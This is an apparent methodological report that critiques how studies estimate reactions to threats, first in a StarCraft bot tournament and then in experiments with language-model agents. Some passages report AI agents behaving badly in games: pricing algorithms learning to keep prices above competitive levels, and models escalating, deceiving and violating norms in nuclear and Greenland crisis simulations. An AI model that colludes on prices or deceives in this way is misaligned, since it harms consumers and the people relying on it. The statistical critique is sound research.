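| Race | Air threats that also count as anti-air | Other air threats | Cloaked threats that also count as detectors | Other cloaked threats |
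|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | Interceptor, scout, arbiter, corsair | Carrier | Observer | Dark templar |
| Terran | Battlecruiser, wraith | Science vessel | None | Wraith, ghost |
| Zerg | Mutalisk | Cocoon, queen, guardian | None | Lurker |

Seven of the 12 air threats also count as air defence, and the carrier effectively does too, because it attacks by launching interceptors. Only one of the five cloaked threats, the observer, also counts as a detector. Building aircraft will therefore often raise an attacker's own measured anti-air, but building cloaked units usually won't raise its measured detectors.

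This could make a large reaction look much smaller. Suppose both players own 1,000 points of anti-air, and neither total would change without the threat. The attacker adds 500 points of mutalisks, which raises its logged total by 0.41. The defender responds by doubling its anti-air to 2,000, which raises its logged total by 0.69. The regression uses the difference, about 0.29, which is almost the same as the published 0.30. Under the paper's interpretation, that estimate would mean a 29% increase, even though the defender's anti-air doubled.

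The overlap might also explain why the air coefficient is larger before the sighting than after. An attacker that is saving for its first aircraft may delay buying other anti-air units, which would widen the gap in the defender's favour. Once the aircraft arrive, each additional mutalisk or corsair narrows the gap.

Nobody has tested this explanation, and it would be weaker if the regression had only separate constants for agents, windows and matches. The attacker would then be one of many comparison cases, so its aircraft would have a smaller effect on the estimate and the overlap would explain less of the difference between the two threats.

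The recordings contain enough information to test whether the overlap is responsible. An analyst could compare matches where the opponent's fleet consists of mutalisks with matches where it consists of guardians, which cannot attack other aircraft. If the overlap is responsible, the estimated reaction should be clearly larger for guardians. The comparison would be imperfect because guardians also appear later in a match and threaten buildings and ground troops differently, which might affect how bots respond to them.

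### The causal forest

Amos-Binks and Weber also used a causal random forest, which estimates how reactions vary between bots and over the course of a match. The forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the observations into small groups with similar features, such as windows around the tenth minute in which a Zerg bot owns between 6,000 and 8,000 points in total. Within each group, the method subtracts the average outcome of the unthreatened windows from that of the threatened ones. It then averages the differences over all the trees.

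The features were the value of everything the agent owned, the window, the agent's name, its race and an identifier for the match. The estimated reactions were 3.58 for cloaking (standard error 0.97) and 3.68 for aircraft (standard error 1.35), both statistically significant.

For cloaking, the forest's estimate is close to the regression's 4.13. For aircraft, it is about 12 times the regression's 0.30. Amos-Binks and Weber attribute the difference to the forest's ability to find interactions between agents and conditions such as army size or game time, which the regression lacks. That may be part of the reason, but the two methods also make different comparisons. The forest does not subtract an agent's earlier holdings or its opponent's current ones. It treats a threatened and an unthreatened window as comparable if they share the listed features.

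The overlap in the unit lists could therefore explain the larger air estimate, since an attacker's mutalisks no longer cancel part of the defender's reaction. But an error in the forest could explain it equally well. Two matches can be alike in time and total wealth and still differ in strategy. If opponents tend to build aircraft in matches where the defender was already producing dragoons or marines, the forest counts those units as a reaction. The match identifier is unlikely to prevent this, because a tree would have to separate thousands of matches by splitting on a single feature.

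The size of the forest's estimate is also a reason for caution. An increase of 3.68 would multiply anti-air by about 40, raising the average holding from 1,324 points to more than 52,000, about seven times the average value of everything an agent owned. Zeros can inflate the estimate, as they can for detectors, but the regression estimate for the same outcome was 0.30.

The forest gave no usable estimates of anticipation. Its estimates were −603 for cloaking and −371 for aircraft, with standard errors of 0 and 15,014. These values are impossible on a logarithmic scale, where even an agent with 160,000 points of countering units has an $\ln(1+Y)$ of only about 12. Amos-Binks and Weber report that the method did not converge, and they do not interpret the results.

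They attribute the failure to the regularity of the bots. Each match has at most one lead window, the one just before the first sighting, and because bots execute their build orders precisely, it tends to come at the same time in every match. Once the forest has grouped observations by time and agent, either nearly all or nearly none of the windows in a group are lead windows. The method divides by the estimated probability that a window is a lead window, so a probability of 0.001 turns an ordinary difference of 0.6 into 600.

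Amos-Binks and Weber note that the regression did not have this problem. But it has to estimate anticipation from the same data. If a bot always sees a given opponent's aircraft in window 12, the matches between those two bots contain no example of window 11 that isn't followed by a sighting. The regression has to compare window 11 with other windows and other opponents, assuming that the constants make them comparable. A linear regression can return a precise coefficient from such data, where the forest produces an absurd one. The small standard errors on 3.07 and 0.84 are therefore not good evidence that the data can identify anticipation.

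### Individual bots and the interview with McRave's author

The forest also produced curves showing how strongly each bot reacts at different times and levels of wealth. Nearly every bot had a positive and significant reaction to aircraft at nearly every point in the match. Reactions generally grew with the bot's assets, as expected, since a bot with no money cannot buy anything. Some bots reacted less once they were very rich, perhaps because they had settled on a fixed late-game army or were building anti-air units anyway.

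The two best bots, Stardust and PurpleWave, had almost identical curves over time, which is odd because PurpleWave adapts its strategy to earlier matches and Stardust does not. Stardust's author wrote in a comment on Scott's blog that the bot mostly identifies an opponent's strategy by counting units at set times. Stardust could have genuinely reacted to aircraft by training more dragoons and fewer zealots. Alternatively, the trees may rarely split on the agent's name, in which case the forest would give many bots similar curves regardless of how they behave.

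McRave's curve was different, with its reaction to aircraft close to zero for much of the match and rising only very late, while its reaction to cloaked units increased steadily. When Amos-Binks and Weber asked McRave's author whether this was right, he confirmed that the 2020 version did not respond to early aircraft with spore colonies (anti-air buildings) or hydralisks (ground troops that can shoot upwards). He said the bot switched very late in a match to an army that could include hydralisks, which is about when the curve rises.

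The first half of his answer is good evidence for the method. The forest's estimates showed that a strong bot did not react early on, which isn't obvious from the bot's results, and someone who knew the code agreed. The second half is less convincing because if McRave adds hydralisks late in every match, with or without enemy aircraft, the late rise in its curve reflects a build order rather than a reaction. The interview would support the estimate only if the switch depended on what the bot had seen, and the paper does not report whether it did.

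McRave's choice of strategy also complicates its early curve. *AIIDE 2020* reconstructs the bot's strategies from the files it wrote, and McRave's author confirmed the general scheme. Against every race, the bot chose between plans built around mutalisks and plans built around fast zerglings, which are ground troops that cannot hit aircraft. Mutalisks count as anti-air, so McRave's measured air defence rose sharply in mutalisk matches whatever its opponent did, and stayed low in zergling matches. A forest that groups matches by time and wealth would mix the two kinds. Its estimate of zero would be right on average if opponents built aircraft equally often against both plans, and wrong if they built them more often against zerglings.

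The interview covered one bot out of 13 and checked only the shape of a curve from the forest, not the regression's coefficients. The check would be more informative for a bot whose rules for building anti-air are explicit in its code, because an analyst could work out in advance when the bot should react and compare that with the estimate. Amos-Binks and Weber planned to analyse other years of the tournament next, partly to see whether something peculiar to 2020 had influenced their results.

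## What recorded matches cannot settle

Adding other years of the tournament would provide thousands more matches and shrink the standard errors, but it would not remove bias caused by how threats arise, which is much the same every year. The opponent decides when to build aircraft, the defender's own units determine when it sees them, and the match may end before the defender can respond.

### Defenders that find threats sooner

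An agent that scouts more observes threats earlier. Fixed effects control for an agent's steady scouting habits, but not for its choice to scout earlier in some matches than in others. This matters most for cloaked units, because some detectors are also scouts. The Protoss observer extends its owner's vision, so buying one can cause the sighting that the regression treats as the reason for the purchase.

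In a hypothetical case, a bot buys one observer (a detector) per match, in window 12 of half its matches and window 16 of the rest, for reasons unrelated to its opponent. The opponent always has dark templar (cloaked ground troops) at home from window 10, and the observer finds them in the same window the bot buys it. Between windows 11 and 12, the bot goes from zero detectors to one in the matches with a new sighting and stays at zero in the others. Difference-in-differences estimates a reaction of one detector, although the bot would have bought the same observer against an opponent with no dark templar.

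If the observer needs an extra window to reach the opponent's base, the purchase comes just before the sighting and looks like anticipation. Nearly three quarters of the tournament's cloaking gap existed before the sighting, which could result from this delay or from genuine anticipation.

The best reply is to date the threat from a recorded event that the defender's scouting does not determine, such as the window in which the opponent builds its first cloaked unit. Matches in which the defender never finds the unit then dilute the estimate, but an analyst can correct for this. If building the unit adds 0.3 detectors on average and raises the share of defenders that have seen a cloaked unit from zero to 60%, the effect per sighting is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 detectors. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. It is valid only if a unit the defender has not seen does not affect what the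 defender buys. This condition fails if the defender scouts the building that produces the unit.

Amos-Binks and Weber may already have dated threats this way, but their description of the data is too ambiguous to tell. If so, their estimates avoid this problem, but the opponent still had reasons for building the unit when it did.

### Opponents that respond to weak defences

An opponent that scouts a base and finds no anti-air guns has a good reason to build aircraft, so the defender's past mitigation affects whether a threat appears. Imai and Kim pointed out in 2019 that regressions with unit fixed effects assume the opposite, that past outcomes do not affect later treatment.

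Consider a bot that normally holds 6 points of anti-air. In some matches it loses a skirmish in window 10, drops to 2 points and is back at 6 by window 14. Its opponent scouts in window 10 and usually sends aircraft if it finds only 2 points, but never if it finds 6. The bot gains 4 points in the threatened matches. In the unthreatened matches it gains almost nothing on average, since few of them include a lost skirmish. Difference-in-differences therefore estimates a reaction of nearly 4 points, although the bot only replaced its losses. Recording more matches would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

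A longer baseline reduces the error. In a match with a lost skirmish, the average over windows 1 to 10 is 5.6 points, so comparing window 14 with that average cuts the error to about 0.4. This requires more windows per match rather than more matches, and the tournament data have only about ten per player per match. As with imputation, a long baseline also does worse if the two groups were already diverging.

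Another option is to compare threatened matches only with unthreatened ones in which the defender was equally weak in window 10. In this example, both groups recover from 2 points to 6, so the estimate is correctly zero. But this comparison fails if the weakness was part of a plan. Suppose the bot builds zealots in some matches, staying at 2 points throughout, and the opponent sends aircraft in exactly those matches. Then the only unthreatened matches with 2 points in window 10 are dragoon matches after a lost skirmish, which recover to 6. The matched estimate is (2 − 2) − (6 − 2) = −4.

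| Why the defender was weak | Ordinary difference-in-differences | Matched on window 10 | True reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had just lost some units | About 4 | 0 | 0 |
| It planned to build zealots all match | About 0 | −4 | 0 |

In each row, one of the two estimates matches the true effect. An analyst who doesn't know why defenders were weak can report both. If both are clearly positive, neither kind of weakness on its own explains the result.

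Feedback of this kind also affects research on language-model agents outside games. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society*, studied an archive of 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post. They scored how directive each text was by counting phrases that instruct others to act, up to a maximum of 10. In one analysis, they tested whether agents wrote less directively after another agent corrected them. The correction corresponds to the threat in a game, and the change in directive language to the reaction.

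The regression has a constant for each agent and an indicator for its first 5, 10 or 20 contributions after a correction. The estimated effect was negative for all three lengths but not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The regression has no time effects, so it cannot separate a response to the correction from a trend across the whole network. The archive contains only about three contributions per agent, so many corrected agents probably wrote fewer than five contributions after the correction. For them, the regression only compares scores before and after the correction. If the average score fell from 1.0 to 0.6, an agent that ignored its correction could appear to have reacted by −0.4. If the average rose by 0.4, the rise could hide a real reaction of −0.4. The null result is therefore weak evidence that corrections do nothing. The posts have timestamps, so adding a constant for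 each day would be easy.

Daily constants would not remove the feedback, and Manik and Wang's main finding shows that this feedback exists. The odds that a reply was corrective rose by about 14% for each standard deviation of directiveness in the post. An agent that usually scores 1 might write one post that scores 5, receive a correction and return to 1. If its four earlier posts each scored 1, it averages 1.8 over the five posts before the correction and 1 over the next five. The regression gives −0.8, although the agent only returned to its usual score.

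A separate comparison within discussion threads has a similar weakness. Manik and Wang found that the median directive score fell by 0.225 after the first correction in 32 threads, but they included only threads with some directive language before the correction. A group selected for high starting values tends to fall anyway. Across all usable threads, the median change was close to zero, and they acknowledge that the result is sensitive to this selection. Repeating the calculation around the first neutral comment, in threads selected the same way, would show how much of the fall happens without any correction.

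### Matches that end early

A defender that ignores aircraft may lose within a minute or two, and the recording then has no later windows for it. Suppose a bot adds 6 points of anti-air at once in half of its threatened matches and plays on for 20 windows. In the other half, it adds nothing and loses after two. Its average reaction is 3 points per match, but averaging over windows gives

$$\frac{20 \times 6 + 2 \times 0}{22} \approx 5.5$$

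Only the matches in which the bot reacted are left from the third window on, so a graph of the average by window would show 3 points for two windows and 6 points after that, even though the bot had not doubled its defences. Counting each match equally and stopping two windows after the sighting gives the correct 3 points but misses slower reactions.

Matches that end early can create an apparent reaction even if no defender reacts. Suppose half of defenders are rich and add 4 points between windows $b$ and $a$ regardless of threats, while the other half are poor and add nothing. If aircraft eliminate every poor defender before window $a$, the surviving threatened matches gain 4 points. The unthreatened matches gain 2 on average, so the estimate is 2. Using only matches still running in window $a$ does not remove this bias, because the poor defenders who faced no aircraft remain in the unthreatened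 group.

In 2009 the economist David Lee proposed a way to bound this error. In the example, all the unthreatened matches last until window $a$ but only half of the threatened ones do, so only half of the unthreatened matches are comparable with the survivors. The analyst doesn't know which half, so tries both extremes. Keeping the half with the smallest gains gives a baseline of 0 and a reaction of 4, and keeping the half with the largest gains gives a baseline of 4 and a reaction of 0. The true reaction, for defenders that would have survived whether or not they were threatened, is between 0 and 4.

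That range is too wide to be useful, but it narrows quickly as aircraft end fewer matches. If aircraft had ended only 5% of matches, all with poor defenders, the range would be from 0 to about 0.2. The method also assumes that the threat never prolongs a match, which would be false if some defenders delayed their own attack to build turrets.

### Nuclear threats without a baseline

Language models in a crisis game can raise several of these problems at once. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. The players move simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each option has a number that the models do not see, such as 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, 450 for the first tactical strike and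 1,000 for all-out war.

Payne reports that opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, and after 18% of those at 450 or above. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. An appendix table in the preprint instead gives 4 de-escalations in 28 cases at 450 or above, or 14%. With so few cases the difference hardly matters, since one more de-escalation would make the rate 18%. Even if the cases were independent, 4 out of 28 would be compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 31%. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a blog post, gives 25% as the rate after tactical nuclear use, which may be why press accounts give both 18% and 25%.

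A bigger problem is that none of these rates has a baseline: how often the same opponent would have de-escalated in the same position without the threat. In the following table, only the 25% comes from Payne's results.

| | Escalates | Holds steady | De-escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a nuclear threat | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Without the threat, if threats deter | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Without the threat, if threats provoke | 25% | 35% | 40% |

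If the second row were the right baseline, threats would have reduced escalation by 30 percentage points, a substantial deterrent effect. If the third row were right, they would have increased it by 15 points. The published rate is compatible with both. It also treats deterrence as having failed when an opponent that was about to escalate decides to hold steady, even though deterrence is meant to prevent escalation.

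Payne has published the full results, so an analyst could estimate a baseline from turns that followed no nuclear action, but those turns would be a poor match for the turns that did follow one. At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did in 95% of them, so the unthreatened turns would come mostly from opening moves or from unusually cautious pairings. For example, when GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns.

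The threats also depended on how the defender had behaved, because before each move a model sees its opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, and Payne argues that opponents escalated in those games because they had learned that it would hold back. In a simple comparison of threatened and unthreatened turns, GPT-5.2 would therefore be overrepresented among the threatened turns, and its usual restraint could be mistaken for an effect of the threats.

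Some of the most extreme actions are missing from the rates because they ended the game. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks came on the final turn, so the opponent could not respond. Each time, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower option and a random accident built into the game raised it. Such accidents affect 5% to 15% of nuclear-level moves, and only the player who made the move knows it was an accident. Comparing responses to accidentally raised moves with responses to similar moves that went as planned would come close to randomly assigning a harsher threat, but there are few such cases.

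### Bots that remember earlier matches

Payne's models adapt to each other within a game, but most bots in the 2020 tournament also wrote files that they could read in later matches. A match from round 5 may therefore be a poor substitute for one from round 140, even with the same two bots on the same map.

As in the earlier example, an opponent that discovers aircraft in round 20 can inflate the estimated reaction. Comparing neighbouring rounds reduces this error, and a regression can do so by fitting a separate growth curve to each block of rounds. But bots that keep learning need short blocks, which may contain no unthreatened matches. A bot that repeats an opening until it stops winning produces long streaks. If it uses aircraft in rounds 1 to 60 and ground attacks from then on, there is only one switch in 150 matches, and anything else that changed around round 60 could explain the difference.

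Streaks also create the feedback problem between matches. Aircraft win when the defender responds badly, so the opponent keeps using them against defenders that have recently responded badly. If a bot's responses vary for reasons that last several rounds, its threatened matches will overrepresent its bad periods.

Analysing only bots that do not learn would avoid all this but leave almost nothing to analyse. Two bots wrote no files, and the pairing between them is the only one of the 78 that is certainly free of learning during the tournament. Some of the other 11 bots may never have used the files they wrote, which would add a few more pairings. Their authors could confirm this, or an analyst could check the code where it is public.

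### Thirteen bots and thousands of matches

Recorded matches can bias an estimate, and they can also make it look more certain than it is. Amos-Binks and Weber have about 18,000 observations per bot, but they cluster the standard errors by player because a bot's observations resemble each other. Clustering treats the 13 bots as the independent pieces of evidence.

Ignoring such resemblance can produce many false positives. In a 2004 study, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan assigned fictitious laws to American states and found "significant" effects on women's wages in up to 45% of cases, whereas a correct test would have found them in about 5%. Clustering the standard errors largely solves this problem if there are many clusters. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller showed in 2008 that ordinary clustered errors still tend to be too small with between five and thirty clusters, and a tournament of 13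 bots is within that range.

When a match has two players, a regression with a constant for each window of each match fits only the difference between them, so their residuals in each window are equal and opposite. Clustering the standard errors by player counts this one unexplained difference twice, as if it were two independent pieces of evidence. If the 78 pairings were otherwise independent, the variance estimate would be only half of the true variance, and the standard error would be about 29% too small. Clustering by both players at once corrects for this, but there are still only 13 players.

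Cameron, Gelbach and Miller recommend a bootstrap designed for small numbers of clusters. A cruder check is to estimate one reaction per bot and treat the 13 estimates as the whole sample. If they average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.60, the standard error is $0.60/\sqrt{13} \approx 0.17$ and the p-value is about 0.10. Thirteen bots can be enough if their estimates are consistent. If all 13 were positive and independent, a sign test would give p = 0.0002. The estimates aren't fully independent, though, because the bots face the same opponents.

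Whether the bots should count as a sample is debatable. If the question is only how these 13 programs behaved in 2020, the data include all of them, and the remaining uncertainty comes from chance in individual matches, which is very small across thousands of matches. Conclusions about StarCraft bots in general, however, rest on 13 examples. Amos-Binks and Weber write about "the average agent", and if that phrase includes agents outside the tournament, the smaller sample is the right one.

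Researchers face the same choice when they run many copies of one language model. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, created populations of eight copies, gave each copy a private briefing, and had them discuss for 30 rounds how to divide a budget. Each copy answered an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire before and after the discussion, and the researchers measured how far its answers moved, summed over five traits. In two budget scenarios, the answers of copies that had talked moved 0.92 and 0.91 points further than those of copies that had the same briefings but did not talk.

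Eight populations talked and five didn't, and Zheng and colleagues compare the two groups, treating each population as one observation. For their exact test, they list all 1,287 ways of dividing the 13 populations into groups of those sizes and count how many give a difference at least as large as the real one. In one scenario, only the real division gave a difference that large, so p = 1/1,287, or about 0.0008. In the other, p was 0.0039.

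They also ran a smaller experiment that turned off the software the agents used to organise their memories. Three populations talked, and the other three neither talked nor had briefings. The table shows each population's average movement.

| Scenario | Talked | Did not talk | p, counting copies | p, counting populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community grant | 2.00, 2.25, 3.19 | 0.94, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.00000006 | 0.10 |
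| Workforce budget | 1.50, 2.50, 1.56 | 1.13, 1.06, 0.50 | 0.0019 | 0.10 |

In both scenarios, every population that talked moved further than every population that didn't, yet the exact test gives a p-value of 0.10. That is the lowest value it can give, so it doesn't suggest that the effect is absent. There are only 20 ways to divide six populations into two groups of three, and a two-sided test must count both the most extreme division and its mirror image, which makes the minimum 2/20. With four populations on each side, the minimum would be 2/70, or about 0.03, so an extra population on each side would have been more useful than any number of extra copies.

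The study's title claims more than its data show. A shift in the average does not prove that copies within a population became dependent on each other. Correlations between copies in the same population were small, from −0.08 to 0.13, and the highest came from populations that had not talked. Copies that spent the 30 rounds writing alone moved about 0.7 points further than copies that did nothing, and the remaining difference between talking and writing alone was not significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Much of the shift may come from having a long history, whether or not the copy shares it with others.

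Even so, counting populations is the safer choice, because a handful of populations is too few to establish that the correlation is zero. Wrongly assuming that it is zero also matters more as clusters grow. For a simple average, a correlation of $\rho$ within clusters of size $m$ divides the effective number of observations by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. A correlation of 0.13 among eight copies roughly halves it. Among the roughly 18,000 observations of each StarCraft bot, a correlation of only 0.01 would divide it by about 186, so the tournament's 240,023 observations would carry as much information as about 1,300 independent ones.

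## Experiments that assign the threat

In a recorded match, the opponent chooses whether and when to build aircraft, and the factors behind that choice can bias the estimate. An experiment assigns the threat instead of leaving it to the opponent. For example, a tournament organiser could enter an extra bot and randomly choose before each match, with equal odds, whether it builds aircraft or only ground troops. On average, aircraft then appear equally often against weak and strong defenders and in early and late rounds, so the threat no longer depends on anything the defender did.

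### What random assignment changes

Let $Z_g$ be 1 if the draw gives the extra bot aircraft in match $g$, and 0 otherwise. The draw has nothing to do with how the defender would have played, so the matches without aircraft show what the others would have looked like, on average, without the threat. In any window $t$ that every match reaches,

$$E[Y_{itg} \mid Z_g = 1] - E[Y_{itg} \mid Z_g = 0] = E[Y_{itg}(1) - Y_{itg}(0)]$$

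The analyst needs only two averages. Parallel trends holds automatically, in points as well as in logarithms.

This difference is the total effect of the assigned condition, which can be larger than the reaction. In the three-against-one example, the difference in means after the sighting is 4, but the reaction is 2. To separate the total effect from the reaction, the analyst has to know when the sighting happened, and in an ordinary match the timing depends partly on the defender's scouting.

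An experiment on reactions therefore has to set when the threat appears as well as which matches get it. The extra bot could fly its first aircraft over the defender's base in window 12 of every match that the draw selects. The analyst would then compare the selected and unselected matches in windows 11 and 14. If nothing reveals the plan before window 12, the defender can't anticipate the threat, so the whole effect is reaction.

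With random assignment, the analyst doesn't need fixed effects to remove bias from the choice of whom to threaten, but fixed effects can still make the estimate more precise. If some bots always hold 10 points of anti-air and others always hold 2, a separate constant for each bot removes that difference from the comparison. Neither random assignment nor fixed effects help with matches that end early.

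Researchers who test software often don't need to assign conditions at random. Every run starts from the same program, so two sets of runs differ only in the assigned condition and the agent's own randomness. This no longer holds if something else changes between conditions, for example if a provider updates its model during the experiment or calls to the model fail more often in one condition.

### Scripted opponents and forced price cuts

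The simplest way to set when a threat occurs is to write the opponent's moves in advance. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0.

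One scripted opponent always cooperates. Another defects in round 1 and cooperates in the other nine rounds. The defection is a threat at a known time, because the model learns of it just before round 2 and has no earlier sign of it.

The result that attracted attention came from GPT-4, a 2023 model now mainly of historical interest. It cooperated in all ten rounds with the opponent that always cooperates. With the opponent that defected once, it cooperated in round 1 and defected in the other nine. Its defection rate therefore rose from 0% to 100% after the threat and stayed at 0% without it, a reaction of 100 percentage points.

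An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, defected in nine of ten rounds against the opponent that always cooperated, but in only one of ten against the opponent that had defected once. A single defection by the opponent therefore made the model defect much less often. Without the comparison with the always-cooperating opponent, the model's single defection would look like forgiveness.

Akata and colleagues also told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in every round, including the first. The announcement had changed all ten moves through anticipation, but difference-in-differences would give a reaction of zero because GPT-4's behaviour did not change after the opponent defected.

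Only the move in round 2 responds to the first defection alone. From round 3 on, GPT-4 is also responding to the opponent's continued cooperation after GPT-4 itself defected. The models ran at temperature 0, which makes them choose the most probable move each time, so repeating the game would mostly reproduce the same moves. The 100 points describe one sequence of play rather than an average over many.

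A learning agent can replace the script if the researcher overrides one of its moves. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market until their behaviour settled. The algorithms had learned to keep prices above the competitive level. The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, let it return to its learned strategy, and tracked both prices. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices gradually rose again over the following periods.

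This experiment also measures the reaction to a threat at a known moment, separately for each period. The baseline is easy to work out because play had settled. Suppose both algorithms had been charging 1.80 and would have continued without the cut. If the rival charges 1.65, 1.72 and 1.80 in the three periods after the cut, its reaction is −0.15, then −0.08, then zero. A simple before-after comparison, which fails for a StarCraft bot with a growing army, works here because $Y(0)$ is flat. A regression with one coefficient for all three periods would give the average, about −0.08, and hide that the reaction was temporary.

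### Scripted partners in a shared emergency

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested newer models alongside scripted players in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability $p$. A player's contribution is its mitigation, and an equal split of the target is 2 units per player per round.

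In 1,000 of the study's 3,950 games, one model played with five identical scripted partners. In each game, the partners either always contributed the same amount (0, 2 or 4) or copied the group's average. Each of the five models played 200 of these games, spread over five levels of $p$, without being told that its partners were scripts.

When the partners contribute either nothing or the maximum, the outcome is settled well before the last round. For example, if the partners contribute nothing and the model contributes 2 per round, the pool holds 12 units after round 6. Even if all six players contributed the maximum in the last four rounds, they would add only 96 units, too few to reach the target. If the partners always contribute the maximum of 4, they reach the target by round 6 at the latest, and any later contribution is wasted, whatever the model believes about its partners. The table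 gives the average contribution per game before and after the outcome is settled.

| Model | Partners give 4: before | Partners give 4: after | Partners give 0: before | Partners give 0: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

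With partners that gave nothing, Gemini's contributions fell from more than 2 units per round to almost none. When it played with copies of itself, it gave 2 units in nearly every round until the end, so its contributions would probably not have fallen without the scripted partners. Qwen gave about 3 units per round before and after the outcome was settled, so it did not react. Huynh and colleagues note that the prompt does not show the running total, so some of the wasted contributions could be arithmetic mistakes.

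The change at settlement estimates a reaction to an event at a known moment, while comparing partner types estimates the total effect of playing a whole game with one type of partner rather than another. For every model except Grok, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across games with fixed-amount partners. The probability of catastrophe, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%, so these models hardly adjusted to the size of the danger.

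### War rates in a security dilemma

Many experiments assign a threatening situation for the whole game rather than a threat at a particular moment. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), agents choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacks. The game ends after the first period with an attack, or after ten peaceful periods.

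In the baseline, two agents play without knowing how long the game will last and cannot communicate. Three other conditions each change one feature, by adding a third agent, announcing that there are exactly ten periods, or letting the agents exchange public messages. Four models each played 20 games per condition, for a total of 320 games across all models. The table shows the share of games that ended in war. The figures for individual models are calculated from the published differences.

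| Model | Baseline | Third agent | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Chupilkin also runs a regression with a constant for each model. It estimates effects of 16.3 points for a third agent, 35 for a known end and −22.5 for messages, which exactly match the differences between the averages in the last row. They had to match because every model played the same number of games in every condition, though he presents the regression as a robustness check.

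The constants do improve the precision. The standard error for messages is 5.8 points with them and would be about 7.7 without them. Getting the same precision without the constants would have taken about 75% more games, assuming that the runs are independent.

These estimates measure the total effect of playing under the rules the agents read. None of them measures a reaction to an attack, because the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. In the baseline, 51 of the 52 wars began in period 1, before either agent had seen the other do anything, so the agents were attacking because of the rules.

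The outcome is also measured for the whole game, not for each agent. War breaks out if any agent attacks, so adding a third makes war more likely even if none becomes more aggressive. If each agent had attacked independently and as often as in the two-agent games, the war rate would have risen from 65% to about 71%, which accounts for roughly 6 of the 16 points.

The rest reflects a change in behaviour. The share of agents that attacked rose from 49% to 62%, and this individual rate is closer to the sense of mitigation used in the rest of this report. To measure a reaction in this game, an analyst would have to let it continue after an attack and force one agent to attack in a chosen period.

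### The Greenland matches

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight language models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. Six models took part in each game, one per role. In each of five rounds, the models chose at the same time from eight actions, four of which count as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and leaving an alliance. Adl and Williams completed 3,604 of the 3,840 planned games.

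The experiment used four versions of the text that introduces the scenario. The baseline describes the dispute, the "coercion prime" presents American coercion as a real possibility, the legal version stresses Greenland's right to self-determination, and the fourth is mixed. In the English-language games, escalation made up 10.7% of actions in the baseline and 28.6% with the coercion prime. All eight models scored higher with the coercion prime on a broader index of escalation, deception and norm violations. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose by 0.015 and Kimi K2.6's by 0.183.

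Adl and Williams mislabel this comparison "difference-in-differences". It subtracts only one average from another, which is enough in an experiment.

The 17.9-point increase is again the total effect of a set-up. Every role received the same text, including the United States, so the prime may have made the United States more coercive and the others more defensive. The United States supplies one sixth of the actions, so its escalation rate would have had to rise by more than 100 percentage points to explain the whole increase, which is impossible. The other players must have escalated more too, but they could have been responding to the text or to each other's moves. Giving the prime to one role at a time would help separate these two causes.

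Escalation with the legal text was 10.9%, only 0.2 points from the baseline. Adl and Williams conclude that the text counteracts coercion because the rate under the coercion prime was 28.6%, but the four-way design implies that the legal games did not include that prime. Whether the text counteracts coercion depends on the mixed games, and the paper does not report their escalation rate.

Adl and Williams also disclose serious problems with the data. Some of the games came from a stand-in program that produces artificial responses, not from language models. Their classifier labels 1,160 of the 3,615 archived files as artificial and 270 as uncertain, and it labels no Danish or Chinese game as real. They therefore base their main conclusions on English games only. But the 77,137 English actions they analyse correspond to all 2,572 English games, including 317 artificial and 70 uncertain ones,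 together 15% of them.

If the doubtful 15% of games are spread evenly across conditions, they cannot account for the whole effect. In the worst case, every action in them would be an escalation under the coercion prime and none would be in the baseline. The escalation rate in the real games would then be about 16% under the prime and 12.6% in the baseline, a much smaller increase. If the doubtful games are concentrated in one condition, they could account for the whole effect. Rerunning the analysis on only the 2,185 real games would show whether the effect remains.

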